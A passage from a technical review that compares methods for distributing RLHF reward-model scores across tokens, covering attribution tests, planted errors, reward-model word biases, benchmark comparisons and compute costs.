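Let the reward model score this answer −2 and the version with "11" 4. After "Apollo", the policy writes "11" five times out of six and "12" otherwise, so the expected score at that point is 3. Once it has written "12", every likely ending scores about −2. The reward model's prefix score stays at 1 when "12" appears and falls to −2 only at "Armstrong", where the name and the number clash. With these made-up numbers, the methods penalise different words:

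| Method | Measurement | "12" | "Armstrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Prefix score falls from 1 to −2 at "Armstrong" | 0 | −3 |
| ABC | Attention weights of 0.05 and 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Occlusion | Score is 2 without "12" and −1 without "Armstrong" | −4 | −1 |
| Change in expected final score | Falls from 3 to −2 at "12" | −5 | 0 |

RED describes the prefix scores exactly, and the reward model scores "11" 6 points higher than the error. But RED puts the penalty on "Armstrong", which correctly answers half of the question. With a low $\lambda$ and a critic that hasn't learned to correct for this, PPO would make the policy less likely to name him.

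### Checking a split against the reward model

The most common check of an attribution is the deletion test, which works as follows for a reward model:

1. Rank the tokens from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Remove the top token, or replace it with something neutral, and score the text again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no tokens are left, and average the scores along the way.

A low average is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from the blank text and adds tokens in the same order, so a high average is good in that test. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses two shorter versions that remove tokens only once. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after removing the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency measures how well those tokens preserve the score on their own.

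Here are both tests for "slow but moving", using the scores from the film review table:

| Split | Order | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED, Shapley or occlusion | moving, but, slow | −1, −2, 0 | −1 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |
| ABC | moving, slow, but | −1, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |

ABC does worse on both tests. RED, Shapley values and occlusion tie, even though RED gives "slow" a score of −2, its Shapley value is −2/3 and occlusion gives it +1. The tests use only how each method ranks the tokens, so they don't measure differences in the size and sign of the rewards, which reinforcement learning uses.

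The order of the tokens is also sensitive to noise. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) ran both tests on Llama and Mistral models and found that methods with dense attributions are at a disadvantage, because a little noise is enough to swap words in the ranking. A score spread over 500 tokens would leave many of them nearly tied. The two tests can also give opposite results. *EvalAttAI* (2023), which studied image classifiers, found that attributions that did well on deletion did badly on insertion and vice versa.

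More basically, deleting a word produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts masking as a valid test only if the model was trained on masked text, and ordinary reward models were trained only on complete responses. The score may therefore drop because the missing word mattered, or just because the text is broken.

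The choice of replacement also affects the results. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared erasing or masking words with having another model write plausible substitutes. The altered text was out of distribution for instruction-tuned models unless the substitutes were plausible, and the ranking of attribution methods changed with the kind of replacement. Reward models usually start from instruction-tuned models, so the same may well be true of them. Deletion also favors occlusion and Shapley values, which are themselves computed by removing tokens.

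*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses more natural edits in a similar test of reward models. It describes why one response outscored another, for example that it "clarifies ambiguous categories with explanations". It then adds that feature to a response or removes it, and checks that the score rises or falls accordingly. The explanation being tested concerns a feature of the whole response, not a token's share of the score.

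Another check is to replace the reward model's parameters with random numbers and compute the token scores again. If the new scores look much the same as the original ones, the scores can't depend much on what the reward model learned.

A milder version randomises only the scalar head. This would change the token scores from RED's differences and the gradient methods, since both depend on the head. ABC's attention weights would stay the same, because the model computes attention before the head, and only the score that multiplies them would change. A more informative test for ABC would compare the reward model's attention with that of the language model it started from. If the weights barely differ, they reflect general properties of the text and have little to do with human preferences.

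### Planting errors

Token scores can't reveal an error that the reward model misses, even if they describe the model perfectly. One way to test for this is to change a single fact in a good response, score both versions, and check whether the total falls and whether the largest drop is on the changed word. If the total doesn't fall, then in a conserving split, where the token scores add up to the total, any decrease on the changed word must be offset by increases on other words.

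Besides the Fibonacci example, Nikulkov tried this on a small algebra problem. The third step of the wrong solution concludes from $2y = 2$ that $y = 2$. With his modified training, the score stayed level through the two correct steps and dropped sharply on the tokens that contained the error.

Another of his examples shows that a negative token reward can reflect style rather than an error. In answer to a question about the capital of Italy, "It is Rome" loses points at "It is" and gains them back at "Rome". The answer is correct, but the reward model scores direct answers higher.

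Language models that act as judges have been tested with more planted errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) put a different error into each of seven copies of a data science project. Several models graded every copy three times. The original averaged 95%, and only invented data lowered the mark substantially. A copy that falsely claimed its model adjusted for latitude still got 90%, and one that presented a correlation as a causal effect got 93%.

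Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The study planted 60 errors of each of eight kinds in correct answers. The checks that relied on a language-model judge withheld 70–90% of the planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. The system also withheld a third or more of the correct answers left unchanged, so the 70–90% is partly due to its tendency to withhold answers whether or not they are wrong.

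The gap could be wider in RLHF. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring text, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that don't lower the reward model's score.

### Which words raise and lower the score

Reward models also react to words that are not errors. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as the complete answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and about 256,000 for the Gemma models.

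Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and gave its lowest scores, below −9, to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first at 3.36, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both put terms for minorities near the bottom, with "blacks" at −9.25 on the Gemma model and "homosexuals" at −11.31 on the Llama model.

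Christian's team compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Among more than 7,000 items, the site's visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The team suspects this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, because identity terms appear disproportionately often in responses that people reject. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

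Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held for all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, for eight with "greatest" and for seven with "worst". Common words are often positive, so the team controlled for sentiment. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

As an example of such a bias, suppose a true and helpful answer scores 3, but only 1 if it contains an identity term. Under the terminal reward, the missing 2 points lower the reward-to-go of every token equally, and the policy learns only gradually which word was responsible. RED, Shapley values and occlusion can put the whole −2 on the term itself. This split is more faithful to the reward model, but it may also teach the policy to avoid the term sooner. With RED, or with Shapley values that add up to the score, the best policy stays the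 same, bias included. Occlusion doesn't guarantee the same best policy, because its token rewards needn't add up to the score. ABC would give the term a positive reward here, because the total is positive.

The bias towards common words would similarly raise their scores slightly, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this bias may contribute to chatbots' generic style.

However, a word's score as a complete answer may differ from its effect inside a sentence. The study's results apply most directly to RED's reward for the first token, which depends on the score of a one-token response. On the Gemma model, the best and worst single tokens were about 14 points apart, so first-token rewards could be very large. For longer text, the team used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the highest-scoring strings it found were ungrammatical, and one for "What is the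 best thing ever?" scored 9.68. A fluent policy with a KL penalty would rarely write such strings, and the team says it is unclear what effect these biases have during RLHF.

### Comparing token scores with labelled errors

If people mark the faulty passages in a response, we can check whether the tokens inside those passages get lower rewards than the rest. A convenient measure is the probability that a random token inside a marked passage has a lower reward than a random token outside it, which would be 50% by chance. Suitable labels already exist. Nikulkov cites work from 2023 in which people marked irrelevant or incorrect passages, and hallucination datasets mark unsupported claims in the same way.

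The labels are somewhat imprecise. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), four language models each proposed the token where a response went wrong, and people then checked the cases where at least two agreed. The check allowed a difference of three tokens in either direction. In the Moon example, annotators might reasonably mark "12", "Neil Armstrong" or both, since a passage label marks the false text rather than the choice that made it false.

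First-error labels are more specific. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, asks for the first wrong step or a verdict that the whole solution is correct. A model that scores steps can answer by picking the first one below a threshold, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets at 0.5. The final result combines the accuracy on wrong solutions, $a$, with the accuracy on correct ones, $b$:

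$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that calls every solution correct has $a = 0$ and therefore gets 0.

Nikulkov tested ABC by adding up its token rewards into a running score and measuring how that score changed over each step. For each of the outcome-trained Llama models, he chose the threshold and the measure of change, from several options, that worked best on the GSM8K part of the benchmark. The table gives F1 scores.

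| Method | Labels used in training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Final answers | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| Prefix scores after modified training | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, which compares two models' token probabilities | Final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | Individual steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

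The first two rows use the same reward model, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from reading its attention instead of its prefix scores. ABC's poor result makes sense because all its rewards within a solution have the same sign, so a step can stand out only by receiving more attention. Still, the result isn't hopeless for this benchmark, on which two process reward models trained on step labels averaged only 26.6 and 28.4.

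The second row is also the closest thing to a test of RED, because one of the measures Nikulkov considered, the change in prefix score over a step, is the sum of RED's rewards for the tokens in that step. But this reward model was trained to score unfinished text, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model, whose prefix scores are much less reliable. Even with the modified training, the average was just under 24 when the data were general preferences instead of mathematics, so the training data mattered as much as the choice between attention and prefix scores.

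These methods also needed some step labels to choose the threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a process reward model on final answers alone, has the same problem, because final answers can't show which setting locates errors best. PPO uses the rewards directly and doesn't need a threshold, so a split could do badly on ProcessBench and still give the policy useful information. The benchmark also covers only mathematics and labels whole steps, while most of the splitting methods target single tokens in ordinary conversation.

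### Comparing token scores with sampled endings

The first wrong step isn't always the costly one. The policy may notice a slip and correct it, or it may take a correct step that leads nowhere. What matters for training is how a token changes the expected final reward under the current policy, which *OPPO* (2026) calls the ideal token-level advantage. One can estimate it directly:

1. Stop the response just before a token and sample $K$ endings from the policy.
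2. Do the same just after the token.
3. Score all the complete responses and subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat for many tokens and check how well the differences match the split's rewards.

VinePPO, a 2025 method, uses such samples in place of a critic during training. Zhang cautions that the estimate is valid only for the sampling procedure that produced it. For example, feeding a prefix back into the model as text can give slightly different results from resuming the original run. Zhang recommends repeating the procedure on identical prefixes to measure how much the results vary by chance.

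The main obstacle is the number of endings the test needs. If the scores of the endings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages, each over $K$ endings, has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/K}$. With 64 endings per prefix that is 0.18, which is enough to detect a disastrous token but not a typical one. Detecting an effect of 0.05 at two standard errors takes 3,200 endings per prefix, or about 1.6 million in total to test every token of a 500-token response. A realistic test would use whole sentences or a random sample of tokens. It would also miss whatever the reward model misses, unless something else, such as a checker for mathematical answers, scored the endings.

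*InT* (2026) avoids this extra work by giving the model a reference solution. The model compares its attempt with the reference, identifies the faulty step and proposes a replacement. This works because comparing two solutions is easier than finding one. One could test a split of the score the same way, by checking whether replacing the most heavily penalised step raises the success rate more than replacing another step does.

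Nikulkov made a comparison that took less compute, using only the ending each response already had. Early in a response, the modified reward model's scores were too low for the preferred responses and too high for the rejected ones, and both errors shrank towards the end. That pattern would appear even with the best possible forecasts, because nobody can know halfway through which response people will prefer. The large jump in score that often came at the end-of-sequence token matters more for token rewards. Some jump is justified, since stopping rules out any further mistakes, but RED would assign all of it to that one token.

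He also used the modified reward model as PPO's critic, after light fine-tuning. The resulting policy performed about as well as one from ordinary PPO, winning 33.7% of comparisons and losing 34.3%. This is weak evidence about the scores of individual tokens, because the runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline.

### Examples chosen by the developers

Papers on splitting often print a few examples instead of running such tests. Cao and colleagues show one for SCAR, the review with scenes that were "disturbing to sit through". The signs of its rewards are mostly what a reader would expect. But it isn't clear that "disturbing" was a mistake, because the prompt, "While some scenes were", almost requires a criticism followed by a "but", and the review had a high score of 10. The example therefore has no known right answer to check the rewards against. Some of the smaller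 rewards are also hard to interpret. The word "and" gets +0.5, which is as large as the penalty for "disturbing".

Hu and colleagues print four excerpts for DATC. In two good responses, the method gives a very high weight to "accurately", in a phrase correcting "the Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and to "accountable", in advice about managers. In two poor responses, it concentrates suppression on "Google", an answer the clues in the question didn't support, and on "water", in a list of things that help wildlife in the Amazon.

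The last case is less convincing than it looks. The response put the rainforest's heavy rain under the heading "Tap water". The mistake is "Tap", since "water" alone would have been a fine heading, and after "Tap", "water" was the obvious next word. The example resembles the Moon answer, where the penalty lands on the word that completes the error rather than on the choice that led to it.

Even four flawless examples would be weak evidence, because almost any method can produce them. Suppose a method assigned its weights at random, and a reader would accept one token in ten as a sensible place for a high weight. Among the 25 highest-weighted tokens of a 500-token response, the chance of finding at least one sensible token is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. Someone who could choose from thousands of responses would find many good examples. It would be fairer to pick the responses at random, show readers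 the real weights next to shuffled ones, both unlabeled, and ask them to choose between the two.

### Which methods have faced a direct test

Among the splits, ABC was tested against labelled error locations and did poorly. RED's rule was tested this way only with a specially trained reward model. For SCAR, the mixture of SHAP and LIME, P2T, Grad2Reward and DATC, the developers offer training results as evidence, and some papers add examples or controls such as shuffled weights, which the next section covers.

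Training results are a poor substitute for checking token scores directly, even when explaining failures. When ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in Li and colleagues' experiments, they suggested that attention weights don't capture the true credits. Nikulkov's result makes that plausible, but Li and colleagues' experiment can't separate inaccurate weights from other causes, such as the bias of a non-causal split or poorly chosen settings.

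Koo and colleagues search for the mixture of SHAP and LIME that works best for training, whether or not it marks the right words. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* describes P2T's token rewards as more accurate than easily computed proxies such as a token's entropy, but its evidence is the accuracy of the trained policies. The paper also acknowledges that its influence scores can be noisy or imprecise. To limit the damage from a wrong influence score, P2T gives every token the full score of its step.

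## How the methods compare when tested side by side

Each splitting method outscored ordinary training in most of the tests its own developers ran. Three groups also compared their method with ones developed by others. Li and colleagues compared RED with ABC, Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with ABC, and Hu and colleagues compared DATC with RED and P2T. In all of these comparisons, the group's own method got the highest reward.

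### ABC in the RED and SCAR experiments

The table gives mean rewards on test prompts after PPO training. The last row comes from Cao's team and the others from Li's.

| Task and base model | Terminal reward | ABC | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 (RED) |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 (RED) |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 (RED) |
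| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 (RED) |
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 2.85 | 4.35 (SCAR) |

ABC did worse than the terminal reward in all four of Li's comparisons and clearly better in Cao's, even though three of the five comparisons use the same summarisation task. Its worst result was on Nectar with LLaMA3, where reinforcement learning with ABC lowered the model's score from 2.513 to 2.482. The GPT-4 evaluation also favoured the original model, preferring its responses 52.5% of the time and the ABC model's 28% of the time.

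The arbitrary zero point of the reward model might explain part of this. ABC gives every token a reward with the same sign as the total score, and the LLaMA model's responses on Nectar averaged −1.845 before training, so at first most tokens, including good ones, would have been penalized. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, average rewards were well above zero. But LLaMA3's responses on Nectar also scored above zero from the start, and ABC failed there too, so the zero point can't be the whole explanation.

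Cao's team used Chan's code for film reviews and dialogue. They couldn't reproduce the results for summaries with it, so they switched to the code from Huang's team. Their positive result for ABC therefore comes from a different implementation than Chan's, and they also used a much smaller model.

The judges' verdicts are less favourable to ABC than its reward of 2.85. On summaries, the judge preferred SCAR to ABC 60.3% of the time and to the terminal reward 61.2% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, ABC would therefore beat the terminal reward in only about 51% of direct comparisons, whereas the 1.25-point gap in reward would imply 78%.

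The same calculation for dialogue uses win rates of 54.9% against ABC and 56.3% against the terminal reward, and again implies that ABC would beat the terminal reward about 51% of the time. With around 1,000 responses per comparison, the plausible range is roughly 47% to 56%. Chan's team measured 69% for ABC against the terminal reward, with the same type of policy and the same reward model.

These two figures may differ because ABC learns faster but doesn't end up much better. If Chan's runs with the terminal reward could still have improved when they stopped, while Cao's had levelled off, ABC would look good in Chan's paper and ordinary in Cao's. Neither paper reports the judge's preference at several points during training, which would settle the question.

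### RED and P2T in the DATC experiments

Hu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each method, starting from the same lightly fine-tuned version. They also asked seven people to pick the best of four responses to each of 120 prompts, and counted how many prompts each method won by vote.

| Method | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Prompts won in the human vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
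| Before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 7.00% | 3.15% | |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.39% | 28.49% | 20 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.40% | 29.68% | 18 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.21% | 22.30% | 4 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.57% | 39.31% | 78 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.62% | 26.99% | |

RED's poor result is hard to interpret because Hu's paper doesn't explain how the team used RED's token rewards. If GRPO used RED's totals, the two rows would describe the same algorithm, as with RLOO. The 4.7-point gap means the team must have used the token rewards in some other way. The result also contrasts with Li's much smaller study, in which people preferred RED to PPO.

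If Hu's team weighted each token by its own change in score, misleading prefix scores would have directly affected the updates, since GRPO has no critic to correct them. The experiment is a good reason not to add RED to GRPO in whatever way they did, but it is weaker evidence about RED with PPO.

This comparison may barely have tested P2T, because the method divides the score of each reasoning step and the reward model here scores only whole responses. If Hu's team treated a response as one long step, the average token weight in a 500-token response would be 0.2%, and P2T's usual settings would change the average token's reward by 0.1%. In that case, P2T should perform about the same as GRPO.

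P2T compared more favorably with other methods on reasoning tasks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* compares it with PRIME, which trains a reward model alongside the policy and derives token rewards from it, and SPRO, which uses the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's token probabilities. All runs used the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and training problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks was 33.5% for GRPO, 36.0% for PRIME, 38.4% for SPRO and 40.7% for P2T.

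P2T had an advantage in that comparison because it uses a process reward model already trained to judge individual steps. PRIME has to learn its reward model from final outcomes, and SPRO has no separate reward model. The 2.3-point gap between P2T and SPRO could come from better information, better placement of the credit, or both.

### Placing credit well or paying it early

The uniform split tests how much of a gain comes from early payment alone, and both Chan's team and Cao's included it.

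| Experiment | Terminal reward | Uniform split | Informed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 (ABC) |
| Chan, summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 (ABC) |
| Chan, dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 (ABC) |
| Cao, film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 (SCAR) |
| Cao, summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 (SCAR) |
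| Cao, dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 (SCAR) |

In Chan's dialogue experiment, the uniform split gained 0.66 points and ABC gained 0.77, so nearly all of ABC's benefit could have come from giving the reward earlier. In Cao's dialogue experiment, the uniform split did worse than the terminal reward. The results were reversed on film reviews, where the uniform split helped in Cao's experiment but not in Chan's.

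The results conflict partly because Chan reports averages over training, while Cao reports test scores at the end. For dialogue, the model trained with the uniform split may have learned fast and then settled at a lower score, which would fit the bias of non-causal splits.

This explanation doesn't work for film reviews, where the uniform split looks bad during training in one paper and good at the end in the other. A likelier reason is that the terminal reward is unstable. Its results in Cao's runs vary by ±0.86, against ±0.02 for the uniform split, so one or two failed runs may have lowered its average.

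The informed split averaged higher than the uniform one in all six rows, although ABC's lead on summaries is within the error and its lead on dialogue is only 0.11. SCAR's leads are between 1.1 and 2.7 points. These results are decent evidence that placement matters, but the uniform split isn't a clean control, because it also affects response length. Shuffling SCAR's rewards within each response would be a better test, because it keeps their sizes and signs.

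Chan's experiment with fixed-length reviews is the clearest evidence for rewarding tokens before the end of a response. Some runs with the terminal reward collapsed on long reviews, and splitting the reward evenly over the tokens was enough to prevent this. The dense rewards even reached higher scores on long reviews than on short ones.

#### Adding noise to RED

Li's team tested how accurate the token rewards need to be. They added random noise to the reward of every token before the last, then subtracted the sum of that noise from the last token's reward, so the total stayed the same. At the highest setting, the noise had the same standard deviation as RED's rewards within the response. Training on Nectar still reached a higher reward than with the terminal reward alone. (The text gives the base model as LLaMA and the figure's caption as LLaMA3.)

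Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a redistribution needn't be optimal to help, but it supports a narrower claim. Even at the highest noise setting, the noisy rewards have a correlation of about 0.71 with the original ones, so much of RED's signal remains. The noise is also unrelated to which token the policy chose, and over many responses it averages out to zero at every token, so it slows learning but doesn't pull it in a wrong direction.

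More data doesn't correct a method that repeats the same error, such as always giving full stops too much reward. This may be why ABC did worse than the terminal reward on the same dataset where RED still worked with a lot of noise added to its rewards. A harder test would replace RED's rewards entirely with noise, or consistently move them all to the wrong tokens.

#### Shuffling DATC's weights

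Hu and colleagues computed DATC's weights as usual, then shuffled them at random among the tokens of each response. The reward fell from 13.35 to 10.73, about the same as plain GRPO's, and the win rates fell slightly below GRPO's. Uneven weights therefore don't help by themselves, and DATC's gain depends on which tokens get which weights.

A token's position may still matter more than its content. For example, if DATC tended to put high weights near the start of a response, shuffling would destroy that pattern too. Giving each response the weights of another response of similar length would keep the pattern but remove the link between the weights and the tokens' content. The result also comes from a single base model, and Hu's team reports no measure of its spread.

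#### Why these controls disagree

Separating the PPO experiments from the GRPO experiments resolves much of the conflict. Under PPO, a terminal reward is slow to affect early tokens. Giving some of the reward earlier reduces this delay even if the per-token rewards contain no information about which tokens matter, so the uniform split can help, and adding noise to RED's rewards doesn't cancel the benefit.

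GRPO has no such delay because every token gets the response's full advantage in the first update. Giving reward earlier therefore wouldn't help, and DATC doesn't do that anyway. DATC can help only by choosing the right tokens, and it doesn't help when its weights are shuffled.

So when splitting the reward across tokens improves PPO, the gain may come mostly from compensating for a critic that learns slowly. Raising $\lambda$ could give some of the same benefit, but none of these papers compares the two.

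### How far to trust the scores

Most of these gains are in the score from the reward model used to train the policy. On Nectar with LLaMA, that reward model scored ordinary PPO's responses above the original model's on 91% of prompts, but PPO's responses won only 52% of GPT-4's comparisons, leaving out ties. For RED, the two figures were 98% and 74%. Both measures put RED ahead of PPO, but the reward model's scores show a large improvement from both methods, while GPT-4's judgments show a clear improvement from RED and almost none from PPO.

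The reward model and GPT-4 sometimes rank two models in opposite orders. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, DPO beat the original model on 59% of the prompts according to the reward model, but on only 11% of the prompts where GPT-4 preferred one of the two responses. With LLaMA on TL;DR, ABC had a lower reward than PPO but a higher win rate when GPT-4 was the judge (60.5% against 56.5%).

The DATC experiments are stronger on this point, because two benchmarks with outside judges and a human vote all put DATC first. The human result is probably more lopsided than people's individual preferences were, because Hu's team counted a prompt as won by whichever response got the most votes from seven people. With two responses, if each voter independently had a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the better one would win 71% of prompts.

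Two of the four teams don't fully report how much their results vary between training runs. Hu and colleagues give the spread for DATC but not for GRPO, P2T or RED, and Li and colleagues don't give it for any method.

Li's experiments with RLOO give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. If they used only total rewards, then plain RLOO, RLOO with the mixed version of ABC and RLOO with RED are the same algorithm. On Nectar they scored −0.079, −0.724 and 0.253, a range of almost 1 point. RED's 0.35-point gain over PPO with Qwen2.5 would then mean little, but its gains of 2.0 points with LLaMA and 1.7 with LLaMA3 would still be larger than that range. On TL;DR the range is 0.008, twice RED's gain over PPO with LLaMA. If the experiments instead adapted RLOO to use token rewards, this estimate doesn't apply.

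Tuning can also bias a comparison. All these groups gave the competing methods the same general training settings, but settings that work well for one reward may be poor for another. The new methods also have an extra setting that the baseline lacks, such as how much of the terminal reward to keep. Li and colleagues note that finding the best value for RED takes several experiments.

DATC's extra setting is the largest weight a token may get. Hu's team tried 2, 4 and 8 and reported the main results at 4, which was best on every measure. DATC's gain over GRPO on AlpacaEval was 12.2 points at 4 but only 4.1 at 2. DATC still beat GRPO on all four measures at each of the three values, so choosing the best value can't explain the whole gain, but it may explain a good part of it.

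Zhang audited how 42 papers on credit assignment report their baselines, compute budgets, overhead and uncertainty, and deliberately didn't combine their results into a leaderboard. The comparisons here support that decision. ABC ranks above the terminal reward in two papers and below it in a third, and RED ranks above ordinary training in one paper and far below it in another.

### Cost

The methods differ much more in cost than in anything else.

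| Method | Extra work for each response | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform split | None | None |
| RED | Apply the scalar head at every token | Minimal |
| ABC | Read one row of attention weights per head | Almost none |
| P2T | One backward pass through the process reward model | Not given in GPU hours |
| DATC | One backward pass, plus sums over the vocabulary | 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time for the whole run |
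| SCAR with phrases | Score many partly blanked versions | 7 hours per 1,000 steps |
| SCAR with single tokens | Score many more of them | 48 hours per 1,000 steps |

When ABC or RED reduces the number of training steps, it also reduces GPU time. On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half as many steps as ordinary PPO, so it should have needed about half the computation.

The time SCAR spends on extra scoring can cancel out its faster learning. In Cao's single-run comparison on summaries, SCAR with phrases did better than all the baselines for the same GPU time, but SCAR with single tokens did worse than ABC.

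Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO over the same number of responses, which gives DATC about 9% more GPU time. That difference is too small to explain their largest gain in reward, which came with the Llama base model. The average reward over the last 25 batches was 14.14 for DATC and 7.72 for GRPO, a gap of 6.4 points. Training GRPO for 9% longer would add about 23 batches, and at its average rate of improvement it would gain roughly 1.5 points.

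P2T also uses compute to run a process reward model, which ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems doesn't need because a program can check the answer. A fair comparison per GPU hour would include the time spent running that model, and arguably the time spent training it.

### Who ran the tests, and at what scale

All three groups that tested another group's split were introducing a competing method, so they had more reason to tune their own method carefully than the rival's. Results in which a rival did well are therefore more informative than those in which it did badly. By this standard, the most credible outside result is ABC's gain over the terminal reward in Cao's summarisation runs, although little of that gain appeared in the judge's evaluations. RED did badly on every measure in Hu's experiments, so they provide no such result for it.

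The experiments are also small. The largest policy in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, and Hu's team trained it on 2,000 prompts with three GPUs, updating only a small set of added parameters. Cao and colleagues used a single GPU and list larger models as future work. Chan and colleagues call their dialogue experiment a proof of concept because developers of modern dialogue systems train with orders of magnitude more computation than they had.
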